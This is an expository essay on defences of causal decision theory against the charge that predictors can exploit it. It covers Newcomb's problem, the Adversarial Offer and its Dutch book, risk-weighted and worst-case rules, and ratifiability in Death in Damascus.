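# Defences of causal decision theory against the charge that it can be exploited

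## Causal decision theory and the charge of exploitability

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore whatever the act merely reveals about facts the agent cannot influence. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), holds that an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. The two usually agree. For example, on both theories, a student who wants to pass an exam has reason to study, because studying raises the chance of passing and is also a good sign that the student will pass.

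Causal and evidential decision theory disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss does not affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, which gives this example, describes the causalist as concerned with an act's efficacy and the evidentialist with its auspiciousness.

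In this literature, a predictor is someone who forecasts an agent's choice better than chance and arranges the payoffs before the agent chooses. The choice cannot alter the payoffs, but it is evidence about them. Critics of CDT have used this difference to build cases in which someone with access to such forecasts takes money from causal decision theorists who know the rules and could have declined to take part.

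### The two formulas

Both theories score an act by a weighted average. Divide the ways the world might be into states, written K, so that exactly one of them obtains and the agent has no influence over which. Let P(K) be the agent's probability for K, and V(A, K) the value of doing act A when K obtains. The scores, summed over all the states, are:

- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A, K)
- EDT: E(A) = Σ P(K given A) × V(A, K)

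CDT and EDT differ only in the probabilities they use as weights when evaluating acts. CDT uses the same probabilities for every act, those the agent holds without updating on the act. EDT evaluates each act using the probabilities the agent would hold on learning that this act was performed.

A causal theory can use states the agent cannot affect because those states describe what the agent's acts would bring about. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), David Lewis took each state to be a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent now does. "I pass if I study and fail if I don't" is part of one such state. The student cannot make that dependence hold, but if it does hold, V(A, K) is higher for studying than for not studying.

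### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, split the two theories. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The agent knows that yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

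| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. EDT gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

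EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. CDT uses the probability p that the agent, while still deliberating, gives to the million being there. The expected value of one-boxing is then p × $1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. An agent confident of two-boxing will set p at about 0.01, which gives $11,000 for two-boxing and $10,000 for one-boxing. For an agent confident of one-boxing, p will be about 0.99 and the values $991,000 and $990,000. CDT's advice here does not depend on what the agent expects to do, unlike in most of the cases that critics have since devised.

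With these sums of money, EDT favours taking one box even if the predictor is much less accurate, as long as its accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes ways to achieve sufficient accuracy with present-day technology, and argues that taking both boxes is plainly right in those cases. But Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and a chooser who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

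Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* defends the causal score, despite those totals, with a smaller version of the problem. The agent must take box L or box M, and a 90% reliable predictor has filled them. If the predictor forecast L, then L holds $100 and M holds $110; if it forecast M, then L is empty and M holds $10. EDT scores L at $90 and M at $20. Now suppose an evidentialist is choosing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see into both boxes. Oliver begs for M, as he would whatever he saw, but the evidentialist takes L. The evidentialist would even give up $60 of Oliver's money to stop him from reporting the contents, because hearing the report would lead to choosing M. Gallow concludes that the option that gives the best news is sometimes a bad choice. Stalnaker had made a related point in a 1972 letter to Lewis, published as Stalnaker (1980), that a two-boxer who had chosen otherwise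 would have changed the fair odds on the million being there, but not whether it was there.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers nonetheless almost always get a million, and two-boxers a thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reports the taunt that gave this complaint its name: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? He replies that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded in 1978 that a good predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the irrational act caused the reward.

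James Joyce later endorsed the same reply, and Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), develops it with an analogy. There are still two boxes, but an observer puts in the million whenever the agent has blue eyes. Blue-eyed people happen to take one box, and green-eyed people happen to take both. The blue-eyed grow far richer because of what the observer offers them, even though each of them forgoes $1,000 every time. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, one-boxers likewise owe their millions to a feature of their brains.

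Gibbard and Harper had a further argument, which Gallow retells in *Riches and Rationality* as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. In this version, both boxes are transparent. Fred sees the million, takes only that box and leaves the $1,000 behind. His choice is irrational even by the standards of EDT, because once he can see what the boxes contain, his choice gives no further evidence about their contents. But Fred ends up richer than the one-boxer, who played the same transparent game and saw that the box that could have held $1 million was empty. If riches showed rationality, Fred would be the more rational of the two.

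The one-boxer in the conversation answers that Fred had different evidence and so was making a different choice, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers in the original problem have the same options and the same information. The two-boxer replies that a fair comparison must also hold the opportunities fixed, by asking what one-boxing would have earned over the long run of games that two-boxers actually face. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing would have earned $10,000 a game on average, while taking both boxes earns $11,000.

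A neutral rule for fair comparison might be that two groups' winnings reflect on their decisions only if their circumstances match in everything except the decision and whatever it makes a difference to. If "makes a difference to" means "causes", the contents of the opaque box have to match, and the taunt fails. If it means "is evidence for", the contents may vary with the choice, and the taunt succeeds. Causalists and evidentialists disagree about exactly which of these matters to rational choice, so the argument has force only for someone who has already given up the causal reading.

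Lewis also thought the matter a standoff, but for a different reason. He tried to devise a problem in which the predictor rewards in advance the choice that EDT, rather than CDT, counts as irrational, and found that none was possible. Once the predictor convincingly announces a large reward for a choice, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it. Evidentialists can therefore still believe that nobody foreseeably gets rich by being irrational, and causalists can still deny it.

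In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) responds to the taunt with a game in which evidentialists foreseeably do worse. A player sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down", and a predictor who has forecast the player's strategy then guesses how the coin fell. Followers of EDT say "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, which reveals the result to the predictor, and they average 42 units. Followers of Gallow's version of CDT say "Up" both times, so the predictor has to guess at random. They receive 400 when the coin lands heads and the predictor guesses wrong, and they average 127. If that 400 were reduced to less than 60, EDT would do better, even though this payoff has no bearing on the one decision where the two theories differ. Since changing such a payoff can reverse the result, average winnings seem a poor way to choose between theories.

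### Losing what one could have kept

The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem misses a gain, but nobody takes money from him, and he leaves with at least $1,000. The predictor cannot easily profit by charging for entry, because a causalist who expects the opaque box to be empty will not pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, accept that this is why the old complaint about two-boxing never settled the debate. They look instead for cases in which a causalist voluntarily takes a loss.

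No theory of choice can promise the highest payoff in all circumstances, because somebody may reward the followers of a rival theory. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT order from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The better meal is no evidence for CDT. But such a host cannot make guests lose money if they are free to leave with what they brought, and Oesterheld and Conitzer build this freedom into their cases. They add that, although a person might reasonably ignore Newcomb's problem on the ground that nobody will ever offer it, other people have an incentive to set up a variant if causalists will pay to take part in it.

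The reply about unequal opportunities does not obviously apply when the agent can refuse and keep exactly what he had, whatever the forecast. V(A, K) for refusal is then zero in every state, so its value is zero on both theories. This outcome is available to every agent, so one who pays and on average ends up poorer cannot say, as Lewis's two-boxer could, that the better result was never on offer.

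Wells gives an example in which comparing winnings is clearly fair. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and people may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Payers lose $2,000 on average and the others gain $1,000, and since the coin treats everyone alike, only their decisions explain the difference. The predictor cases are partly similar, because everyone can refuse on the same terms, but the contents of the other options still depend on the forecast. A causalist can therefore reply that paying may have had a positive expected utility by the causal weights when the agent chose it, and that calling the result an expected loss already uses the evidential weights. The same reply can be made to Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, in which a seller fills boxes according to which one she expects the buyer to leave.

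Exploitation means getting an agent to give up money, for certain or on average, when the agent knows the rules and could have refused at no cost. If the loss is only on average, people can dispute whose average counts. Oesterheld and Conitzer go on to construct a Dutch book because a certain loss avoids this dispute.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side. In its simplest example, someone believes both a statement and its denial to degree 0.51. This person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1. The charge against CDT uses a slightly wider notion, in which each offer is acceptable to the agent when made but the offers together guarantee a loss. The book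 is diachronic when the offers come at different times.

Philosophers dispute how much a Dutch book proves. People can decline bets, and most never meet a clever bookmaker, so many philosophers treat the sure loss as a sign that the agent's valuations conflict. That diagnosis is easier to accept when the agent holds all the valuations at once than when it holds them at different times. Some also hold that a Dutch book proves little if the bookmaker needed information the agent lacked. This objection seems to threaten any scheme that relies on a predictor, but Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid it by having a third party make the forecast and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer.

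Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) can say that the cases in which it appears exploitable are impossible or irrelevant, or that losing the money is acceptable. They can also amend the theory while keeping its recommendation to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One amendment permits only ratifiable options, which are those that still look best once the agent believes it will choose them. Another has the agent deliberate until its beliefs about its own choice settle, and only then apply CDT's formula. Other defences appeal to what the agent could have done earlier, such as signing a contract that penalises the later choice or adopting a plan to follow through. A final defence distinguishes acts from dispositions. It holds that it may be rational for an agent to make itself into a one-boxer if the predictor has not yet examined it, even though taking one box remains irrational.

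## A seller who predicts which box you will buy

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. So if she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes do. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer knows all the rules, cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

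| | Forecast: B1 | Forecast: B2 | Forecast: neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds money only if the seller guessed wrong, which has a 25% chance. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. EDT values the purchase by the same calculation, so it recommends buying nothing.

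### Why CDT buys a box

CDT asks how likely each box is to hold money before the purchase counts as evidence. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller forecast B1, B2 and neither. Then:

- P(money in B1) = p0 + p2
- P(money in B2) = p0 + p1

These two probabilities add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1, the total is 1 + p0, which is at least 1. Two numbers below one half add up to less than 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of holding money. Under CDT, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, or $0.50 more than its price.

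Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller predicted he would buy B1, a 30% chance that she predicted B2 and a 10% chance that she predicted neither. B1 then has a 40% chance of holding money, and buying it has a causal expected utility of $0.20. B2 has a 70% chance, and buying it has a causal expected utility of $1.10, so he buys B2. Once he has paid, he treats his purchase as evidence about the prediction and lowers the chance of money in B2 to 25%. He now agrees with the seller that the box is worth $0.75, and he could have foreseen this before buying it.

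Under CDT, refusing is never the best option, whatever probabilities the buyer assigns to the seller's forecasts. Expecting to refuse raises p0, the probability that the seller forecast a refusal. Both boxes are full in that case, so buying looks even better.

The reply about unequal opportunities has some basis here. When the seller correctly predicts that someone will refuse to buy, both boxes on offer are full, while a typical buyer faces one full box and one empty one. But the refuser takes nothing from either box, so their contents do not explain why he ends up richer.

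The example assumes that the buyer has no coin or similar device whose outcome the seller cannot predict. If he used one to pick a box, he would find the $3 half the time and make money, though CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin.

### Paying to avoid the offer

So far, the buyer loses money only on average. A perfect predictor would make the loss certain, but Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a certain loss without perfect prediction. They therefore add an extra offer before the sale. The seller could instead wait until the buyer has bought the box and regrets it, then charge a small fee to undo the sale, but a buyer who knows that this offer is coming may foresee accepting it and not buy the box.

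The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will not offer them if he pays her $0.20. She does not predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

A causalist buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one. Tuesday's purchase is not one of his options on Monday, so he treats it like any other future event and thinks the box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3. He therefore values facing Tuesday's offer at −$0.25 and pays $0.20 to avoid it. This leaves him with a certain loss of $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both to pay on Monday and to buy on Tuesday.

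The Monday payment is sensible for anyone who expects to buy on Tuesday. Even someone who followed EDT on Monday would pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday. So any fault lies in Tuesday's purchase. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, agrees, but denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends that purchase. On the version he prefers, an option must still look best at the time of choice, and neither box does. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes money on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, Schwarz finds no stable choice. He thinks that refusing is intuitively better than buying, and that someone who knows he is inclined to buy anyway could reasonably pay the $0.20.

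Oesterheld and Conitzer sort the possible replies into five types: the cases are impossible, they are irrelevant, CDT's advice in them is acceptable, CDT needs modifying, or its core must be abandoned, including the advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They are unconvinced by the claim of irrelevance, because Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists themselves use to show the merits of their theory.

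The claim that CDT's advice is acceptable is better supported, at least in the Monday version, because a change of mind over time is not always a fault. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined the agent, CDT recommends paying for a way to commit to one box; afterwards, it recommends taking both. A causalist can explain that the advice changes because the agent can no longer influence the contents after the examination. If both boxes are transparent, EDT's advice changes in a similar way once the agent sees inside them. But in the Monday version, nothing like this happens between the two decisions. The seller made her forecast on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. His valuation changes only because the purchase has become his present choice.

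### How accurate the seller must be

The claim that nobody could predict the buyer would be the best defence if it were true, but the seller does not need 75% accuracy. Suppose that, whichever box the buyer takes, the probability that she predicted it is 1/2 + e, for some small e > 0, and that she puts X dollars instead of $3 in any box she expects him to leave.

The buyer gives at least one box a probability of one half or more of holding the prize, so he is sure to buy if X/2 is more than $1, or X is above $2. The seller pays out only when her prediction is wrong, which has probability 1/2 − e, so she profits on average if (1/2 − e) × X is less than $1, or X is below $2/(1 − 2e). Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) therefore ensures that he buys and that she profits on average, and such a prize exists whenever e is above zero.

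| Accuracy | Prizes that work | Example prize | Buyer's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | $2 to about $2.04 | $2.02 | about $0.01 |
| 75% | $2 to $4 | $3 | $0.25 |
| 99% | $2 to $100 | $50 | $0.50 |

To be safe, the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable, and people are not. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors by trying to predict their moves. By October 2020, over about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, or roughly 62% of the rounds that were not draws. A seller who could guess between two boxes that well could use any prize from $2 to about $2.60.

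The comparison is imperfect because the program can watch a player's earlier moves, while the seller may get only one attempt. A good overall record is also not quite enough. Neal requires that in Newcomb's problem nothing the chooser knows, including how his own deliberation has gone, should change his view of the predictor's accuracy. A buyer might know that the seller guesses from her customers' ages, and that he is choosing by the last digit of a banknote. He could then infer little about his own case from her record with other customers. Still, this only helps buyers with unusual habits or inside knowledge, and a seller with many ordinary customers can accept a margin of a cent or two on each.

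A defender could say that anyone so predictable is not really following CDT, because a true causalist would out-think the seller or act randomly enough to defeat her. This makes unpredictability a requirement of the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that a deterministic program whose code the seller has read could then never count as following CDT, however it reasoned. It seems better to accept that predictable agents can follow CDT and to ask whether some modification of the theory would make them refuse the boxes.

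### A buyer who dislikes risk

Refusing is the safe option in Adversarial Offer, so a causalist who gave more weight to safety might refuse. This idea comes from work on a similar case, the Frustrater, which Spencer and Wells present in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes, putting all of it in B if she predicted that the agent would take A, all of it in A if she predicted B, and $50 in each if she predicted the envelope.

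Spencer and Wells favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they think the agent is rationally required to take the envelope here. CDT never recommends the envelope, because the agent is certain that the boxes contain $100 between them. Their causal expected utilities therefore add up to $100, so at least one must be $50 or more. In an everyday case they give with the same structure, a commuter can go home by either of two highways or by ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which one is faster varies from day to day. If commuters think alike, whichever highway this commuter picks will probably be the crowded one. The ferry seems the sensible choice, even though one highway is certainly faster.

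Someone who takes a box here passes up a sure $40 and probably gets nothing, but unlike the buyer in Adversarial Offer, he cannot end up with less than he brought.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that the appeal of the envelope is ordinary aversion to risk, and that a causal theory can allow for it. He uses a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. For cautious people, r(p) is smaller than p. Solomon's example is r(p) = p². A coin toss that pays $100 or nothing has an ordinary expected value of $50, but this function values it at 0.25 × $100 = $25.

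The formula also applies to cases without predictors. Many people prefer one unit of value for certain to a lottery that gives an 89% chance of one unit, a 10% chance of two and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of two units to an 11% chance of one. Standard expected utility theory cannot accommodate both preferences, called the Allais preferences after the economist Maurice Allais. The formula accommodates both if r(p) = p². The first lottery is then worth 0.9901, slightly less than the certain unit, and the 10% chance of two units is worth 0.02, more than the 0.0121 for the 11% chance of one. Solomon does not say whether such preferences are rational, but he argues that causalists can treat the envelope in whatever way they already treat these cases.

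In the Frustrater case, suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that the predictor forecast the envelope and 25% likely that she forecast each box. Each box then has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100. Its risk-weighted value is (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25, so the agent takes the envelope. But if he is nearly certain that the predictor forecast the envelope, he is also nearly certain that each box contains $50, and he takes a box. Solomon accepts this, since he wants to show only that taking the envelope can be rational.

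The same formula applies to Adversarial Offer. If a box has probability q of holding the $3, buying it is worth −$1 + $3 × q². For a buyer who gives each box an even chance, this comes to −$0.25, and he refuses. But he buys if q exceeds about 0.58 for either box. The buyer in the earlier example, who gave B2 a 70% chance, would still buy it. Someone who had been certain that he would refuse, and who thought the seller 75% likely to have foreseen this, would also buy a box. He would give each box at least a 75% chance of holding the $3, so buying either one would be worth at least about $0.69 to him.

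Worse, the seller can raise the prize. With a prize of X, at least one box is worth −$1 + X × r(1/2) or more to the buyer, so he is sure to buy if X exceeds $1/r(1/2). The seller still profits on average if X is below $1 divided by her error rate. If r(p) = p², any prize above $4 guarantees a sale. A seller who is 75% accurate profits only if the prize is below $4, so no prize guarantees her both a sale and an average profit. A seller who is 99% accurate can offer any prize below $100 and still profit. If she offers $99, the cautious buyer values one of the boxes at $23.75 or more above its price, but loses a cent on average. If she offers $50, he still buys, and loses $0.50 on average.

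The buyer would need r(1/2) to be about 0.01 to be sure of refusing the $99 prize. He would then also refuse to pay $1 for a bet that pays $99 if a fair coin lands heads. Being that averse to risk would cost him far more in ordinary life than the seller could take from him.

A variant of the Frustrater also casts doubt on Solomon's diagnosis, though Borchert and Spencer direct it at other theories in *Newcomb, Frustrated*. They double the money in the boxes to $200 and leave $40 in the envelope. They think that if taking the envelope was rational before, it still is, because the predictor frustrates the agent just as effectively. But with r(p) = p², one of the boxes is now worth at least $50 whatever the agent believes, so he never takes the envelope. Anyone who still feels that he should must be responding to something besides moderate aversion to risk.

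Solomon gives the usual causalist reply to anyone who insists that the agent should take the envelope whatever their attitude to risk: the box-takers' poor average is calculated with evidential weights. But a causalist who pays $0.20 on Monday relies on the same kind of average. He accepts it as the right estimate of what he will get on Tuesday, and disregards it only on Tuesday.

### A buyer who assumes the worst

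The proof that CDT recommends buying a box assumed that the buyer assigns a single probability to each forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might instead have a set of probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 probably is. He could then judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set.

Suppose the set runs from the probabilities he would have if he were sure of buying B1 to those he would have if he were sure of buying B2. B1 has a 25% chance of holding money at the first end, and B2 has a 25% chance at the other. The lowest expected value of buying either box is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, while refusing is worth $0 on every distribution. He refuses, and since he expects on Monday to refuse on Tuesday, he does not pay the $0.20 either. The proof no longer applies because the lowest probabilities that B1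 and B2 hold money come from different distributions, so they need not add up to 1. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, since that is $1,000 better on every distribution in the set.

Unlike risk aversion, this rule still protects the buyer when the prizes are larger. If the seller is 99% accurate, the buyer's lowest probability that a given box contains money is 1%, so he values a box that may contain $99 at only $0.99, which is less than its price. He refuses exactly those boxes on which he would lose money on average. The set of probabilities he considers must be wide enough, however. If his lowest probability were 10%, he would value the same box at $9.90 and buy it.

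Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, uses an example from Scott Sturgeon to explain why the buyer's probabilities should be so indefinite even though he knows the seller's record. A box contains coloured balls, exactly three of which are blue, and one of the blue balls has a red spot. If you draw a blue ball, the chance that it has a red spot is one third, but if you do not know the ball's colour, you have no basis for any particular figure. Similarly, an agent can work out from a predictor's record how likely a box is to be empty if he takes it, but not how likely it is to be empty overall. Borchert concludes that an agent facing the Frustrater has no grounds for precise probabilities, and thinks the point carries over to Oesterheld and Conitzer's cases. On this view, if an agent adopts precise probabilities anyway and loses money, the fault is in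 his beliefs and not in CDT.

James Joyce, another causalist, would reply that the agent can work out precise probabilities from how confident he is about what he will do. Borchert objects that the agent would then be using the likelihood of his taking one box as a reason to take the other. Joyce answers that the agent's reason is where the money probably is, and that his likely choice is only evidence of where it is. Borchert does not claim to have settled the matter.

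Even if Borchert is right, indefinite probabilities alone do not protect the buyer. A more permissive rule, which he takes from Isaac Levi, allows any option that is best under at least one of the buyer's probability distributions. Refusing the boxes is not best under any of them, so this rule forbids it. The protection comes from assuming the worst, which has drawbacks in other decisions.

One apparent drawback of imprecise probabilities, that they can lead an agent to refuse a sure gain, is smaller than it looks. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets offered one after the other, which we can suppose are on whether it will rain tomorrow. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not; the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Together they guarantee $5, so Elga argues that a rational agent who knows that both are coming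 will not refuse both. Suppose the agent's probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80%. The lowest expected value is −$5 for the first bet alone and −$7.50 for the second alone. An agent who judged each bet in isolation by its lowest expected value would refuse both and forgo a certain $5. But an agent who looks ahead takes both, because he sees that after accepting the first bet he would accept the second to turn a possible loss into a sure gain. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) likewise argues against Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

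The buyer in Adversarial Offer cannot escape in this way, because he may buy only one box. If he could buy both boxes as they are now filled, he would pay $2 and collect at least $3.

New information causes the worst-case rule more trouble. Grünwald and Halpern's *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains that learning something can widen a set of probabilities, and that the plan that looked best beforehand may then no longer do so. *When Ignorance is Bliss* contains an extreme example, which a bag of balls can illustrate. One third of the balls are red and the rest are white. Each ball also carries a 0 or a 1, but you don't know how the numbers are related to the colours. Someone draws a ball at random and offers you, for $1, a ticket that pays $2 if the ball is white. The chance of white is two thirds, so the ticket is worth about $1.33 and you want it. Suppose instead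 that you see the number on the ball before you decide. For all you know, every ball with that number is red, or none is. Your probability for white therefore ranges from 0 to 1, whichever number you saw, and under the worst-case rule you refuse the ticket.

If you foresee this, you will pay up to $0.33 not to be shown the number. If you pay $0.20, for example, you get nothing more than if you had looked at the number for free, ignored it and bought the ticket. The fee is much like the causalist's payment on Monday, although you are not guaranteed to lose money overall, because the ticket may still win.

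The rule also leads agents to refuse good offers from predictors. Borchert discusses a friendly predictor, who puts money in whichever box she expects the agent to take. Suppose that such a predictor sells boxes for $1, puts $3 in the one she expects the buyer to choose, and is right 75% of the time. Anyone who buys a box gains $1.25 on average. But a buyer with the same wide set of probabilities as before refuses, because his lowest probability that the money is in any given box is again 25% or less. He treats this seller like the hostile one because the rule ignores the correlation between his choice and the contents of the boxes. He would buy if he let his leaning towards one box raise his probability that the money was there. With the hostile seller, though, the same leaning would raise his probability that the money was in the other box, and he would again buy boxes at a loss.

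## Death in Damascus: choosing only what you would still endorse

A buyer cannot settle on either box if leaning towards one makes the other look better. Philosophers knew this pattern long before Oesterheld and Conitzer found a way to profit from it. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, illustrated it with an example from literature. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him at midnight. He can stay there or travel to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death looks for him in the wrong city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting, very reliably, where the man will be.

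Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives dying a value of −100 and escaping a value of 0:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Suppose that Death is right 99% of the time. If the man is sure that he will stay, he thinks it 99% likely that Death will be in Damascus. Staying then has a causal expected utility of −99 and leaving −1, so under CDT he should leave. But if he is sure that he will leave, the values are reversed and he should stay. This is an example of decision instability, in which leaning towards any option makes another look better.

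EDT avoids this problem because it scores both cities at −99 and permits either choice. If the man's mother lives in Damascus and seeing her is worth 5 to him whatever happens, EDT recommends staying, which scores −94, over leaving, which scores −99. Under CDT, the visit does not help him decide, because once he is sure of staying, he still values leaving at −1. Reed Richter argued in the 1980s that such cases show that EDT is the better theory.

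### Jeffrey's test

The usual causalist response uses an idea from an evidentialist, Richard Jeffrey. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he proposed that people should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally made it, no other act has a higher expected value than the chosen one. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) quotes another of Jeffrey's formulations: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

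Jeffrey wanted the test to give causalist answers without mentioning causes. To do this, it has to separate deciding from acting. EDT values an act by supposing that the agent performs it. If deciding on one box in Newcomb's problem were the same as taking one box, an agent who had decided on one box could not evaluate taking both without supposing that he did two incompatible things. Jeffrey therefore considers an agent who has decided on one box but might still fail to take only that one, for example because of a stroke or a dose of truth serum. A change of mind does not count, because then the decision would not have been final.

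Now suppose that the predictor forecast the decision, and that such a slip would be unrelated to the forecast. Once the agent has decided to take one box, the million is 99% likely to be there whether or not he slips, so slipping and taking both would be worth $1,000 more. Therefore, only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable.

Bas van Fraassen showed that this gap between decision and act can make Jeffrey's test fail. Two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent, and each will serve less time by confessing, whatever the other does. Jeffrey's test recommends confessing if one prisoner's slip would be no evidence about what the other does. But suppose that if one slipped, the other probably would too, from the same cause. A prisoner who had decided to confess would then be glad to learn that he had stayed silent by mistake, since the other probably had too. Confessing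 therefore fails the test, and silence passes. Jeffrey was still sure that confessing was right, and while finishing the book he gave up the claim that his test worked in every case.

Sobel doubts that both prisoners would have strokes at once, and offers a case he finds more natural. A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal advertisement flashes exactly when there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only under its influence. If he decided to stay in his seat and then found himself going, that would be strong evidence of popcorn. Staying therefore fails Jeffrey's test and going passes, although the man is nearly sure he would find no popcorn.

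Causalists can avoid these difficulties because they do not need the gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Paul Weirich and William Harper defined ratifiability by supposing that the agent performs the act itself, and used CDT's formula to compare the alternatives. In the notation used earlier, the value of an act B on the supposition that the agent does A is:

- U(B, supposing A) = Σ P(K given A) × V(B, K)

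A is ratifiable if no B scores higher than A on this supposition. The agent uses A only to update his probabilities for the states, then asks how each act would turn out in those states, so he never has to suppose that he does both A and B. Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that A's own score here equals its score under EDT.

Both options in the popcorn case pass this version of the test. Harper's rule is to choose whichever ratifiable option has the highest ordinary causal expected utility, so the man stays in his seat.

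Skyrms also proves that causal decision theory itself leads agents to choose ratifiable options if they know enough about how they will choose. Suppose that an agent is about to receive a last piece of information, and knows that she will then maximise causal expected utility and how she will break any ties. She will choose A only if A is best given the information she receives. A is therefore also best if all she knows is that she received some piece of information that leads her to choose A, which is what she would learn by finding out that she will choose A. So she can be certain in advance that her choice will be ratifiable. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option when he can choose only between the two cities, so he cannot know all this about how he will choose.

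### Letting a coin decide

Harper's remedy is to add mixed acts, in which a chance device with fixed probabilities selects among the options. He assumes that Death can predict which mixed act the man will choose, but not what the device will select. If the man tosses a fair coin, he has an even chance of meeting Death wherever Death goes:

- Death in Damascus: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50
- Death in Aleppo: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50

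Tossing the coin is ratifiable. If the man believes that he will toss it, he has no reason to expect Death in one city rather than the other, so he values going to either city at −50, the same as tossing the coin. Using a device that gave Damascus a 60% chance would not be ratifiable, because Death would do best to wait in Damascus, and a man who expected this would rather go straight to Aleppo.

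Halpern's *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, there is always a ratifiable mixed act, in which the agent lets a random device select an option. Using the device must carry no penalty, so that its outcomes are just those of the options it selects. Using it must also give no evidence about the state beyond what the selected options give. If the device selects A with chance x and B otherwise, the agent's probability for any state must therefore be x × P(state given A) + (1 − x) × P(state given B).

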